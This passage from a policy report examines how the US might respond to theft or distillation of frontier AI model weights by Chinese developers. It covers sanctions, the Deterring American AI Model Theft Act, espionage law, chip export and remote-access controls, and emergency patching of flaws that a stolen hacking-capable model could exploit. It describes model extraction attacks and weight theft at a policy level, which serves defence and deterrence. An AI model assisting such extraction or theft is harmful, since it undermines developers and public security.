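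The memorandum committed the government to sharing information with American developers and exploring ways to hold the distillers accountable, but announced no sanctions. It came three weeks before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, The Next Web noted. On April 24, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about the three companies and sent Beijing a formal message, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026).

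In June, the government came close to penalizing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies by adding them to the Entity List. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved the additions, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Some of the companies, such as the memory chip maker CXMT, were not part of the distillation dispute. Still, the panel's approval suggests that the government did not hold back for lack of evidence.

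The dispute escalated in July, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese model makers with sanctions (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). Kratsios accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build its new model, Kimi K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026). On July 27, China's commerce ministry told the United States to stop its "smearing and sanction threats" and promised "necessary measures" if American actions harmed China's interests. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (Asharq Al-Awsat, *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms*, 2026).

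On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), the advisory listed which American models each company had targeted and called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the companies build their models. Z.AI, for example, had allegedly extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026.

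The agencies were much more cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered requests for comment.

Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* reports that the advisory recommended better detection and more intelligence sharing between companies. The advisory also suggested that developers quietly alter their answers to suspected distillers. The Next Web objects that a developer that suspects the wrong customer would secretly give that customer worse answers. Altering answers would also not work on a stolen copy of the model.

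*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. On October 19, the government sanctioned five Chinese entities, but over the Google secrets that Linwei Ding stole. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to add companies to the Entity List over distillation.

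The advisory came 138 days after the memorandum. At that pace, the government in the example theft would name the companies involved when the model had only 12 days of its lead left, and would not yet have penalised anyone.

Officials might move faster after a weight theft, which is more serious than distillation and more plainly a crime. Distillation also leaves the American companies open to a charge of hypocrisy, since they trained their own models on text and images that they often took from the internet without permission. Just Security replies that the distillers used fraudulent accounts to evade access controls and that their models could end up with the Chinese military. The charge would be weaker still against a company whose weights a state had stolen. But the fear of friction with Beijing, which stopped the Entity List decision in June, would apply just as much to a weight theft,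 and probably more, since the United States would be accusing the Chinese state itself.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

Congress has responded to distillation with a bill that could, with some changes, also help after a weight theft. As introduced on April 15, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the secretary of State 180 days to determine which foreign entities have carried out "model extraction attacks", and the State Department would publish their names. Within 210 days, the agencies that control the Entity List would vote on whether to add certain attackers to it. The president could also choose to freeze the attackers' assets.

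The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill and approved it 43 to 0, according to The Lobby's legislative tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) puts the cost at $35 million through 2031, if Congress provides the money. Just Security thought Congress might attach the bill to the annual defence bill. In mid-November, Hansen was still calling on the government to pass H.R. 8283. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. A separate bipartisan proposal from October would have NIST write guidance on distillation attacks, according to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

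Despite its title, the bill as introduced probably would not cover the example theft. Its opening section mentions model weights, but it defines an attack as "querying" a model to build or improve another one, which does not describe a thief who copies the weights and runs them. The bill also protects only models that customers can reach through an interface the owner controls, and the stolen model is unreleased. Congress could fix both problems by adding a sentence that covers unauthorised copying of weights, whether or not the developer has released the model. The deadlines would still be too long, since 180 days is more than the 150 that remain when the developer discovers the theft.

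Just Security defends the choice to let the president impose sanctions without requiring him to, because he can then offer to withhold them if the companies change their behaviour. This is sound as long as the companies believe he might act, but the decision in June gives them some reason to doubt it. A mandatory trigger would not necessarily solve this. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act has one, but a president who doesn't want to act can decline to make the required finding. The act became law in January 2023, and the government first used it in February 2026, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

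### Sanctions on people who buy or fund stolen secrets

That first use of the trade-secrets act was against Operation Zero, the Russian broker that bought hacking tools from Peter Williams. According to the US State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026), between 2022 and 2025 Williams stole eight zero-day exploits that his employer meant to sell only to the US government and select allies. Operation Zero paid him $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, and it publicly advertises that it resells such tools, including to the Russian government.

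The State Department sanctioned the broker, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and a company he had set up in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts. The department did not have to show who ended up with the tools. OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* (2026), a notice from the Treasury's sanctions office, confirms these listings and adds three associates and another company with an address in Dubai.

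The Treasury also acted under Executive Order 13694, the main order on cyber sanctions. According to OFAC's (2026) legal notice, the part of the order it used covers thefts of trade secrets "for commercial or competitive advantage or private financial gain". That would easily cover a broker that resells stolen weights but not an intelligence service that uses them only for spying, so the government would need another part of the order or a new one to sanction the service. Just Security recommends a new order written for AI models, partly so that the government could ban American cloud companies from serving a target without freezing all its assets.

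The trade-secrets act looks like the better tool for weight theft, because weights that a developer keeps to itself are almost certainly trade secrets. Just Security advises against starting with the act for distillation, because it is unsettled whether a model's answers are trade secrets.

In October, the government used the same act to sanction the five Chinese entities connected to Ding. They include MiraclePlus, an incubator that had given Ding's start-up seed money in exchange for a stake, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions freeze the property of MiraclePlus's funds, cut the funds off from American banks and bar significant American investment in them, but exempt imports of goods, according to OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). China's commerce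 ministry called the sanctions "egregious", said that China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets and again threatened unspecified measures.

MiraclePlus is a useful precedent because an investment company has more to lose from such sanctions than a hacking unit does. After the example theft, the government could warn investors and cloud providers that they risk the same sanctions if they support a company that runs the stolen model. It would have to act much faster than in the Ding case, where the sanctions came three and a half years after his last upload.

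### Why a state may not owe redress for spying

Every country punishes foreign spies under its own laws, but no general treaty forbids states from spying on each other in peacetime. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by a group of international lawyers, concludes that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, though the way a state carries it out might. For instance, if the intruders in the example theft had wrecked the developer's servers to hide their activity, the United States would have a stronger case that the operation broke international law.

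Governments disagree about whether intrusions that only copy data violate sovereignty. France holds that breaking into computers on its territory can violate its sovereignty. Britain does not accept sovereignty as a separate rule that a cyber operation can break.

Whether copying the weights broke international law matters if the United States wants the rival to delete them or pay for them. A state that breaks international law must stop the violation and make reparation, and the injured state may take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the offending state comply. If the copying did not break international law, the rival has no duty to stop or make reparation, and the United States may not take countermeasures. American diplomats can still demand deletion, but the rival could lawfully refuse.

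Most of the measures in the table do not depend on this question. A country can lawfully protest, expel diplomats, restrict its own exports or refuse to trade even when the other side has done nothing wrong. International lawyers call these acts retorsion.

The United States also has reasons not to argue that such spying is illegal. Its own agencies spy extensively, and they would need access to the rival's networks to find the stolen model. After the theft of the US government's personnel records, James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, said that "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". In 2014, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, newspapers reported that the NSA had broken into Huawei's servers, and *Der Spiegel* wrote that the agency had taken source code. Chinese officials would surely raise this if accused of stealing weights.

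The United States replies that governments may spy for their security but should not steal secrets to help their companies compete. That distinction is easier to apply to a warhead design or a paint recipe than to a frontier model, which could help both an army and a search company. The rival could say that it took the weights to study a military threat, and this excuse would be hard to dismiss because the stolen model is unusually good at hacking.

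### The 2015 understanding with China

The United States once got China to accept a distinction between commercial and national security espionage. On September 25, 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" cyber theft of intellectual property to give companies a commercial advantage. This was a political promise, not a treaty. The G20 countries adopted similar language two months later.

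The United States put pressure on China before China made the promise. The US indictment of the five Chinese army officers in May 2014 led China to suspend a joint working group on cyber issues. In late August 2015, the *Washington Post* reported that the administration was preparing sanctions over commercial hacking. Xi was due in Washington within weeks, and a senior Chinese security official flew there first to negotiate.

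For a while, the hacking seemed to decline. FireEye's 2016 report, *Red Line Drawn*, found that break-ins by the 72 suspected Chinese groups it tracked had fallen steeply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the military and his campaign against corruption, which would have stopped some officers from hacking for private profit. Some of the remaining hackers may have become harder to detect. American pressure may have contributed to the fall in known break-ins, but no one can say how much.

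The effect did not last. In 2018, the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still stealing commercial secrets by hacking. That December, prosecutors charged two men they linked to China's Ministry of State Security over a long campaign against technology companies. American officials said the campaign broke the 2015 promise. China denied the charges.

The promise would help little after a weight theft. It does not cover theft for military or intelligence purposes, and a state breaks it only by conducting a theft or knowingly supporting one. Even if the NSA, FBI and CISA are right that the Chinese government knew about the distillation campaigns, knowing about them is not the same as supporting them. A new understanding that named model weights and covered theft for any purpose would be clearer, but the United States would have to accept the same limit on its own spies.

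### Whether sanctions can deter

Before a theft, a state that cares only about costs and benefits will hold back if the penalty it expects is larger than what it would gain. If the weights are worth *V* to it, the victim's government has a chance *p* of identifying it and a chance *q* of then imposing the penalty, the penalty must cost it more than

*S* = *V* / (*p* × *q*)

If *p* is 50% and *q* is 30%, the penalty must cost the state almost seven times what the weights are worth. At $100 million, Banerjee's guess at a buyer's price, that is about $670 million, and a state that expects the model to help its military would value the weights far more highly. If *q* rose to 90%, a penalty of about $220 million would be enough. Making the threat that much more believable therefore deters theft as much as tripling the penalty would. After the 2026 dispute, though, a thief would have little reason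 to put *q* much above 30%.

Once a rival has stolen the weights, a penalty for the theft does not make the model any less useful to it. The United States could offer to lift the penalty if the rival deletes the weights, but nobody could verify the deletion, because a copy fits on a single hard drive.

Z.AI's case is some evidence that a penalty can do little to deter behaviour it wasn't imposed for. The Commerce Department put the company, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. According to the September advisory, the company was distilling American models on a large scale by mid-2026. The listing wasn't meant to stop distillation, and Z.AI had no reason to think that refraining from it would get the company off the list.

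After a theft, the United States can still influence what the rival does next by threatening sanctions for acts it can observe. It could threaten one penalty if a company offers the stolen model to customers, another if the rival passes it to an ally, and a much harsher one if hackers use it against hospitals or power grids. These threats would work best against companies with foreign customers and investors, such as Alibaba. They would do almost nothing to stop a hacking unit that runs the model on one cabinet of chips, and it would be hard to show that a particular attack used the model.

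If the government imposes every available sanction in the first week, the rival will have no further sanctions to fear if it sells the model or passes it on. The government could instead sanction the people and companies directly involved in the theft immediately, to deter other thieves, and tell the rival privately which acts would trigger the remaining sanctions.

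## Restricting the chips needed to run a stolen model

Stolen weights are useless until someone loads them onto chips, so a government that can't recover the weights can still try to limit how many copies of the model the rival runs by restricting its access to chips. The rival gets its chips from several sources, and American rules restrict some of these sources much more effectively than others.

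### Where the rival's chips come from

Nearly all the public evidence on chip supply concerns China. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of what a new restriction could change in the five months left when the developer discovers the example theft.

| Source of chips | Main US rules | Likely effect within five months |
|---|---|---|
| Chips already in China | None that can take them back | Almost none |
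| Legal imports | Export licences | Immediate, but small if China buys few |
| Smuggled chips | The same licences, enforced by investigators and prosecutors | Partial |
| Chips rented abroad | The remote-access rule of November 2026 | Potentially large, after a phase-in |
| Chinese production | Limits on chipmaking machines, advanced memory and orders from foreign factories | Almost none, because they work over years |

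Export rules mostly govern deliveries, so they do little to restrict chips already delivered. On May 31, 2026, the US Commerce Department confirmed that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But it did not tell data centres to stop using the chips they had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

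In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to export chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 to China by introducing case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). A seller may ship China at most half the volume it ships to American customers. Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission in April that, according to the US commerce secretary, China had not yet bought any of these chips (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). Lohn thinks Beijing wants to build up its own chip industry even if this causes shortages for a while. If China is still not buying, stopping these exports after a theft would barely reduce its chip supply.

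Chinese companies have nevertheless smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, according to Lohn. At an assumed $50,000 per chip, the 21 Rubin chips that a cyber unit of 300 agents needs would cost about $1 million, and even excellent enforcement would probably let that many through. Stopping larger shipments is more realistic. Lohn says the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, lacks the money to do so properly. He also expects more bills to collect data on chips' locations, and thinks the benefits are likely to justify some sacrifices even if smugglers find ways around the checks.

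China's chip production is growing, but Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, had about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but the chip shortage limits how many large projects it can run at once.

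### The rule on rented chips

Until November 19, 2026, a Chinese company could lawfully rent American chips abroad that it could not lawfully import. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover selling computing power over the internet. Joint ventures were another route to the chips. Pacific Forum, a research institute, describes a data centre in Malaysia that the Malaysian company YTL developed with China's GDS and that has Nvidia's Blackwell-based servers.

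The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Officials decide on applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs a licence too.

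The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a common older chip, performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 15,832. The threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a large cluster between linked buildings.

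A cyber unit would fall far below that threshold. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 75 of them could hold the 3 terabytes of weights in the example theft and the working memory of 300 agents. Even ten such units would fall under the limit. A deployment of a million agents would need about 250,000 H100s. The threshold makes sense for the rule's stated aim of stopping companies from using American chips to train advanced models, but it is not designed to stop a small team from running a stolen one.

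A rival that wants to hide its theft would be unwise to load the weights onto rented machines, because the data centre's operator or an intelligence agency might find them. It would gain more by renting chips for ordinary work, such as serving customers or training less sensitive models, and using its chips at home for the stolen model.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it describes as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The commerce secretary can add more countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the government has not published its evidence for each of the five. The suspected Megaspeed smuggling case began in Singapore. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson,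 2026) says that an executive there reportedly helped broker $12 billion in deals with Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China.

There are two main exceptions. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without a licence, as long as someone files monthly reports on the shipments (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The limit on remote access also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos to show people. The same chips can run a language model, so someone has to check that customers use them for recommendations.

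Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. After that, according to the rule, those that continue without one could "face future export restrictions". This may not deter an operator that already has all the chips it needs for the next few months. Countries that tolerate evasion face broader threats of import restrictions, tougher licence requirements or a lower status in the US export-control system. The Commerce Department could also put the people and companies involved in the evasion on the Entity List.

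Enforcement depends heavily on private companies knowing their customers. Chip sellers and data centres must look for direct and indirect Chinese ownership, but a front company can hide this ownership, as earlier smuggling cases suggest. Inspectors also cannot see from outside whether a data centre is letting a Chinese customer use 700 chips or 7,000.

### Z.AI and Moonshot

The first evidence on the rule's effects came a week after it took force, in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by The Business Times. The investigation relies on anonymous sources familiar with the plans of Z.AI and Moonshot.

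Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but had not released it by the 26th. One source attributed the delay partly to American companies' better defences against distillation. The new rule is unlikely to have caused this delay, because it had been in force for only seven days and existing rentals still had most of their 90 days left. The same source expects the chip limits to cause a further delay, from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

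Moonshot expects the usual interval between its major releases to grow from about six months to 12 months or more if it loses all access to computing power overseas. The forecast assumes a complete cut-off, whereas the rule allows licences and exempts rentals below the threshold. Moonshot may also be exaggerating, perhaps to persuade Washington that the rule does more harm than good or to prepare investors for delays. Still, the forecast suggests that Moonshot doesn't expect to replace its rented chips easily.

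There is some evidence that defences against distillation have slowed Chinese developers, but so far only predictions that chip limits will. This matters after a theft because a rival with the weights no longer needs to distil the model through the developer's service, so only chip limits would still work.

Z.AI is also trying to get by with less computing power. On November 23 it released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models with two to three trillion. If a rival could shrink the stolen model that much without losing much of its ability, the weights would need about a quarter of the memory, and a given cut in chip supply would hurt the rival less.

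### A cut in supply after the example theft

Suppose the rival has 400,000 chips at home and rents another 100,000 abroad. Each month it gains 20,000 more: 10,000 from its own factories, 5,000 through legal imports and 5,000 from smugglers. Its ordinary services and research use 450,000 chips, and the stolen model gets the rest. These figures are invented. For simplicity, the example treats every chip as a Huawei chip with 96 gigabytes of memory, so a cabinet of 64 runs one copy of the model with about 310 agents.

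On the day the developer discovers the theft, the United States stops legal chip exports, halves smuggling and gives foreign data centres 90 days to stop renting chips to the rival.

| Time since discovery | Copies without the cut | Copies with the cut |
|---|---|---|
| Day of discovery | 781 | 781 |
| 90 days, just before rentals end | 1,718 | 1,367 |
| 90 days, just after rentals end | 1,718 | None |
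| 150 days | 2,343 | 195 |

By day 150, the rival has 23% fewer chips than it would have had without the cut, but it runs 92% fewer copies of the stolen model. The cut reduces the number of agents from about 726,000 to 60,000. The effect is this large because the rival's other work gets chips first. If the rival took 100,000 chips away from that work, it could run 1,757 copies on day 150 despite the cut. A cut in supply therefore forces the rival to choose between the stolen model and its other AI work, and a government that regards the model as a weapon might soon choose the model.

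The timing is a more serious problem, because the largest part of the cut doesn't take effect until day 90. By then the rival has only 60 days of its lead left, and 11% of the stolen model's total value is still to come. If the rental ban had been in force before the theft, the rival would have started 50,000 chips short of what its ordinary work needed, instead of with 50,000 to spare.

No plausible cut would stop the cyber unit, whose 64 chips are one in 6,250 of those that the rival already has at home.

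AI research is easier to slow. A training run that takes three months on 100,000 chips takes roughly six months on 50,000. If the cut slowed the rival's research as much as Moonshot expects its own work to slow, the rival would need ten months to catch up by itself instead of five. That would give the developer and its government more time for the other responses, but it would also keep the stolen model useful to the rival for longer, since the rival would have nothing better of its own.

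### Chinese chipmaking, third countries and retaliation

Critics of chip controls often argue that the controls push China to build its own chips. New chip factories take years to build, so this hardly matters over the five months of the example theft, but it could matter a great deal over a decade, because the United States would lose influence over a rival that no longer needed American chips. If Lohn is right that Beijing already favours Chinese chips when it has the choice, though, one more restriction probably adds only a little to a policy that China would pursue anyway.

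A less familiar objection to chip controls is that they make theft more attractive. A state short of chips gains more than others from stealing a finished model, because it no longer has to train one. Controls that effectively limit training therefore need to be paired with better protection of the weights, but the objection does not justify letting the rival have the chips.

Third countries bear a large share of the costs. According to the Lowy Institute's *Southeast Asia's semiconductor lifeline under threat amid regional rivalry*, Southeast Asia has a $258 billion chip export industry, which accounts for more than a quarter of global chip exports. The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia are already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The rental price of an Nvidia B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour.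 Lost Chinese demand may explain some of that, but part of the fall came before the rule, and prices also move for other reasons.

These governments have mostly cooperated so far. Singapore's ministries said they were consulting the affected companies and did not condone using ties to Singapore to get around other countries' export controls, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026). Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* reports that Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of advanced American AI chips in July 2025. After a weight theft, the United States would need the same governments to inspect data centres within days, which is a lot to ask of countries that have just lost business because of American rules.

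China has also retaliated against earlier controls. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted exports of advanced memory chips and put about 140 organisations on the Entity List, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In September 2025, the United States extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Less than two weeks later, China announced broad controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met that October, both governments suspended their measures for a year. The US government should therefore expect China to respond to an emergency cut within days, probably by restricting minerals. Before announcing the cut, it should work out which American factories would run short.

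### Export controls on the weights

The United States also briefly had an export control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued in the Biden administration's last days, required a licence to export the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the rule of November 2026 formally removed the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster.

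A licence requirement could have been useful after a theft against companies that handled the stolen weights, such as a foreign data centre that knowingly hosted them or a broker that resold them. It would not have stopped a state from stealing the weights, because the state would have ignored it. The government could write a narrower control that covers only stolen weights, which would place almost no burden on legitimate business.

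The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Nvidia's best AI chips in August 2022. It reportedly also used a letter to apply export controls to Anthropic's models in June 2026, but this is unconfirmed. Such a letter would bind the developer and its customers, so it could limit legitimate access to a model but would not affect a copy that the rival already has.

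### Controls imposed now or held in reserve

A threat to cut off chips can deter theft only if the rival still has access to those chips and expects to keep it by not stealing. Controls that the United States has already imposed for other reasons therefore cannot serve as this kind of threat. Holding a control in reserve is better for deterrence, provided the rival believes the United States would impose it. The government's hesitation over the Entity List in June 2026 made that harder to believe.

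However, while the United States holds a control in reserve, the rival can keep buying and renting chips, and a rival that takes the threat seriously will stockpile them. If the threat fails, the rival starts with more chips for the stolen model, and cutting off access may come too late to matter. In the example theft, legal imports of 5,000 chips a month would add 60,000 chips over the year before the theft, enough to run 937 more copies.

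The strength of the threat also depends on what the rival would lose. Threatening to stop sales of the H200 is weak if China does not buy it. Rented chips matter more to Chinese companies, judging by Moonshot's forecast, but the November rule already restricts them. The government could restore some of the lost leverage by using the licences in that rule to let selected data centres serve Chinese companies, subject to inspections and a clear condition that it would revoke the licences after a weight theft. It should grant few enough licences that they don't supply the chips for a national deployment of a stolen model.

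The government would also have to act quickly once the condition was met. The November rule took effect three days after officials filed it for public inspection, because they skipped the usual notice and comment. But it came 18 months after the administration announced that it would replace the Biden framework. An emergency rule could take effect just as quickly after a theft if officials had already written the text, agreed on it with the main host countries, and cut the 90-day phase-in to a week or two for the largest rentals.

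## Emergency patching of the flaws a stolen model could find

Export rules cannot stop the rival from getting a single cabinet of chips, so defenders also have to reduce what a hacking unit could break into with the stolen model. They can do this with a patching surge, an emergency effort to find the flaws the model could exploit, fix them and install the fixes.

### The tools stolen from the NSA

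The closest precedent is a theft of hacking tools from the NSA. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began offering some of them for sale online. The most dangerous was EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in how Windows shares files over a network. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft.

| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|
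| March 14 | Microsoft issues a fix | 0 |
| April 14 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| May 12 | WannaCry, a program that locks files and demands a ransom, spreads with EternalBlue | 59 |
| June 27 | NotPetya spreads with the same tool | 105 |

The warning protected anyone who installed updates within a month, before EternalBlue became public. WannaCry still infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts, and the National Audit Office found that every infected health organisation had unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP and released a free public fix for it only after the attack began.

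NotPetya infected unpatched computers six weeks after WannaCry had shown the danger of delaying patches. It also stole passwords from infected machines and used them to log in to others, so one unpatched computer could infect a network of patched ones.

The NSA may also have waited too long. Seven months passed between the Shadow Brokers' first appearance and Microsoft's fix, though the agency has never said when it realised that EternalBlue was among the stolen tools.

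Defenders would have a harder task after a weight theft. The NSA knew which flaw its tool exploited, but the developer in the example theft does not know which flaws the rival has found and has to find them itself with its own copy of the model.

### The steps of a surge

1. Scan the software. The developer runs the model on its own systems first, then on the most widely used programs. It can scan open-source software, whose code is public, without asking anyone. Companies that keep their code secret would have to share it or get access to the model, which depends on the developer's release policy.
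2. Confirm and rank the findings. Someone reproduces each flaw and judges how much damage it could do. Flaws in machines that anyone can reach over the internet usually come first. Rating flaws one at a time can mislead, because Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that models increasingly link minor flaws into a working attack, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).
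3. Tell the maintainers, the people who look after each program. By convention, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner.
4. Write a fix and test it.
5. Install the fix on every affected machine. Owners often test it again first, and many fixes require them to take the system offline.
6. Replace or disconnect what nobody can patch, such as a router whose manufacturer no longer issues updates.

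Website owners faced a similar emergency in October 2026, after OpenAI's technology helped find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies took websites offline on October 21. Hackers first tried to exploit the flaws on October 17, four days before the fixes, and mass attempts began soon after the fixes came out, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. PHP's developers issued fixes for version 8.2 and later, but users of older versions have to upgrade because those versions get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*.

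Jones (2026) reports in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that the first confirmed successful attack was on a decoy server that researchers had set up to attract hackers. At about the same time, the security practitioner Adrian Sanabria wrote that he had seen no evidence of real breaches through these flaws. He credited luck, since the flaws were very hard to exploit and the public attack programs did not seem to work. A rival with a model that is unusually good at writing such programs could write its own instead of waiting for a public one.

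### Where Project Glasswing got stuck

The best public data on these steps come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can secure their software. The project began in April 2026 with about 50 partners, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

By May 22, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws. The table shows what happened to the more serious ones.

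| High- or critical-severity flaws in open-source software, May 22 | Number |
|---|---|
| Model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some unchecked | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a fix, though Anthropic was still early in the 90-day window. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which covers flaws of every severity, gives June totals of 1,596 reported and 97 fixed.

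The backlog remained large in late summer, almost five months into the project. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic had reported about 2,500. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, but its dashboard listed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. At the average pace until then, Anthropic would need more than three years just to report the rest. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells help with ranking flaws, but his counts come from Anthropic's ledger.

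The slowest part is therefore the human work between finding a flaw and fixing it. Reviewers have to weed out false alarms and correct exaggerated severity ratings. Among the flaws for which the ledger lists ratings from both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that figure probably covers only flaws that already have a fix, which would make the true average longer.

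Companies that fix their own code move much faster. In three weeks, customers of a security tool based on a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of the Firefox browser. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the companies may have started with easier flaws, but they also didn't have to persuade a stranger that a flaw was real. In a surge, the developer should therefore let software companies scan their own code where possible, and send open-source maintainers a tested fix with each report. It could also pay engineers to help the most overloaded projects.

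These figures stop at the fix and don't show how many machines installed it. WannaCry suggests that this step can take just as long.

### Doubts about the gain in finding flaws

Experts disagree about how much better the newest models are at finding flaws. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, says assessments indicate that Mythos Preview advanced most in this area. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier calls the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models simply untrue, and complains that Anthropic withholds the details.

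Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, a program that uses it. On a combined index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range three to 13 months). The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. In May, the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations was 262% above its 2025 level, but Glasswing also provided up to $100 million of free computing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws lies mostly in fewer false alarms and better ranking.

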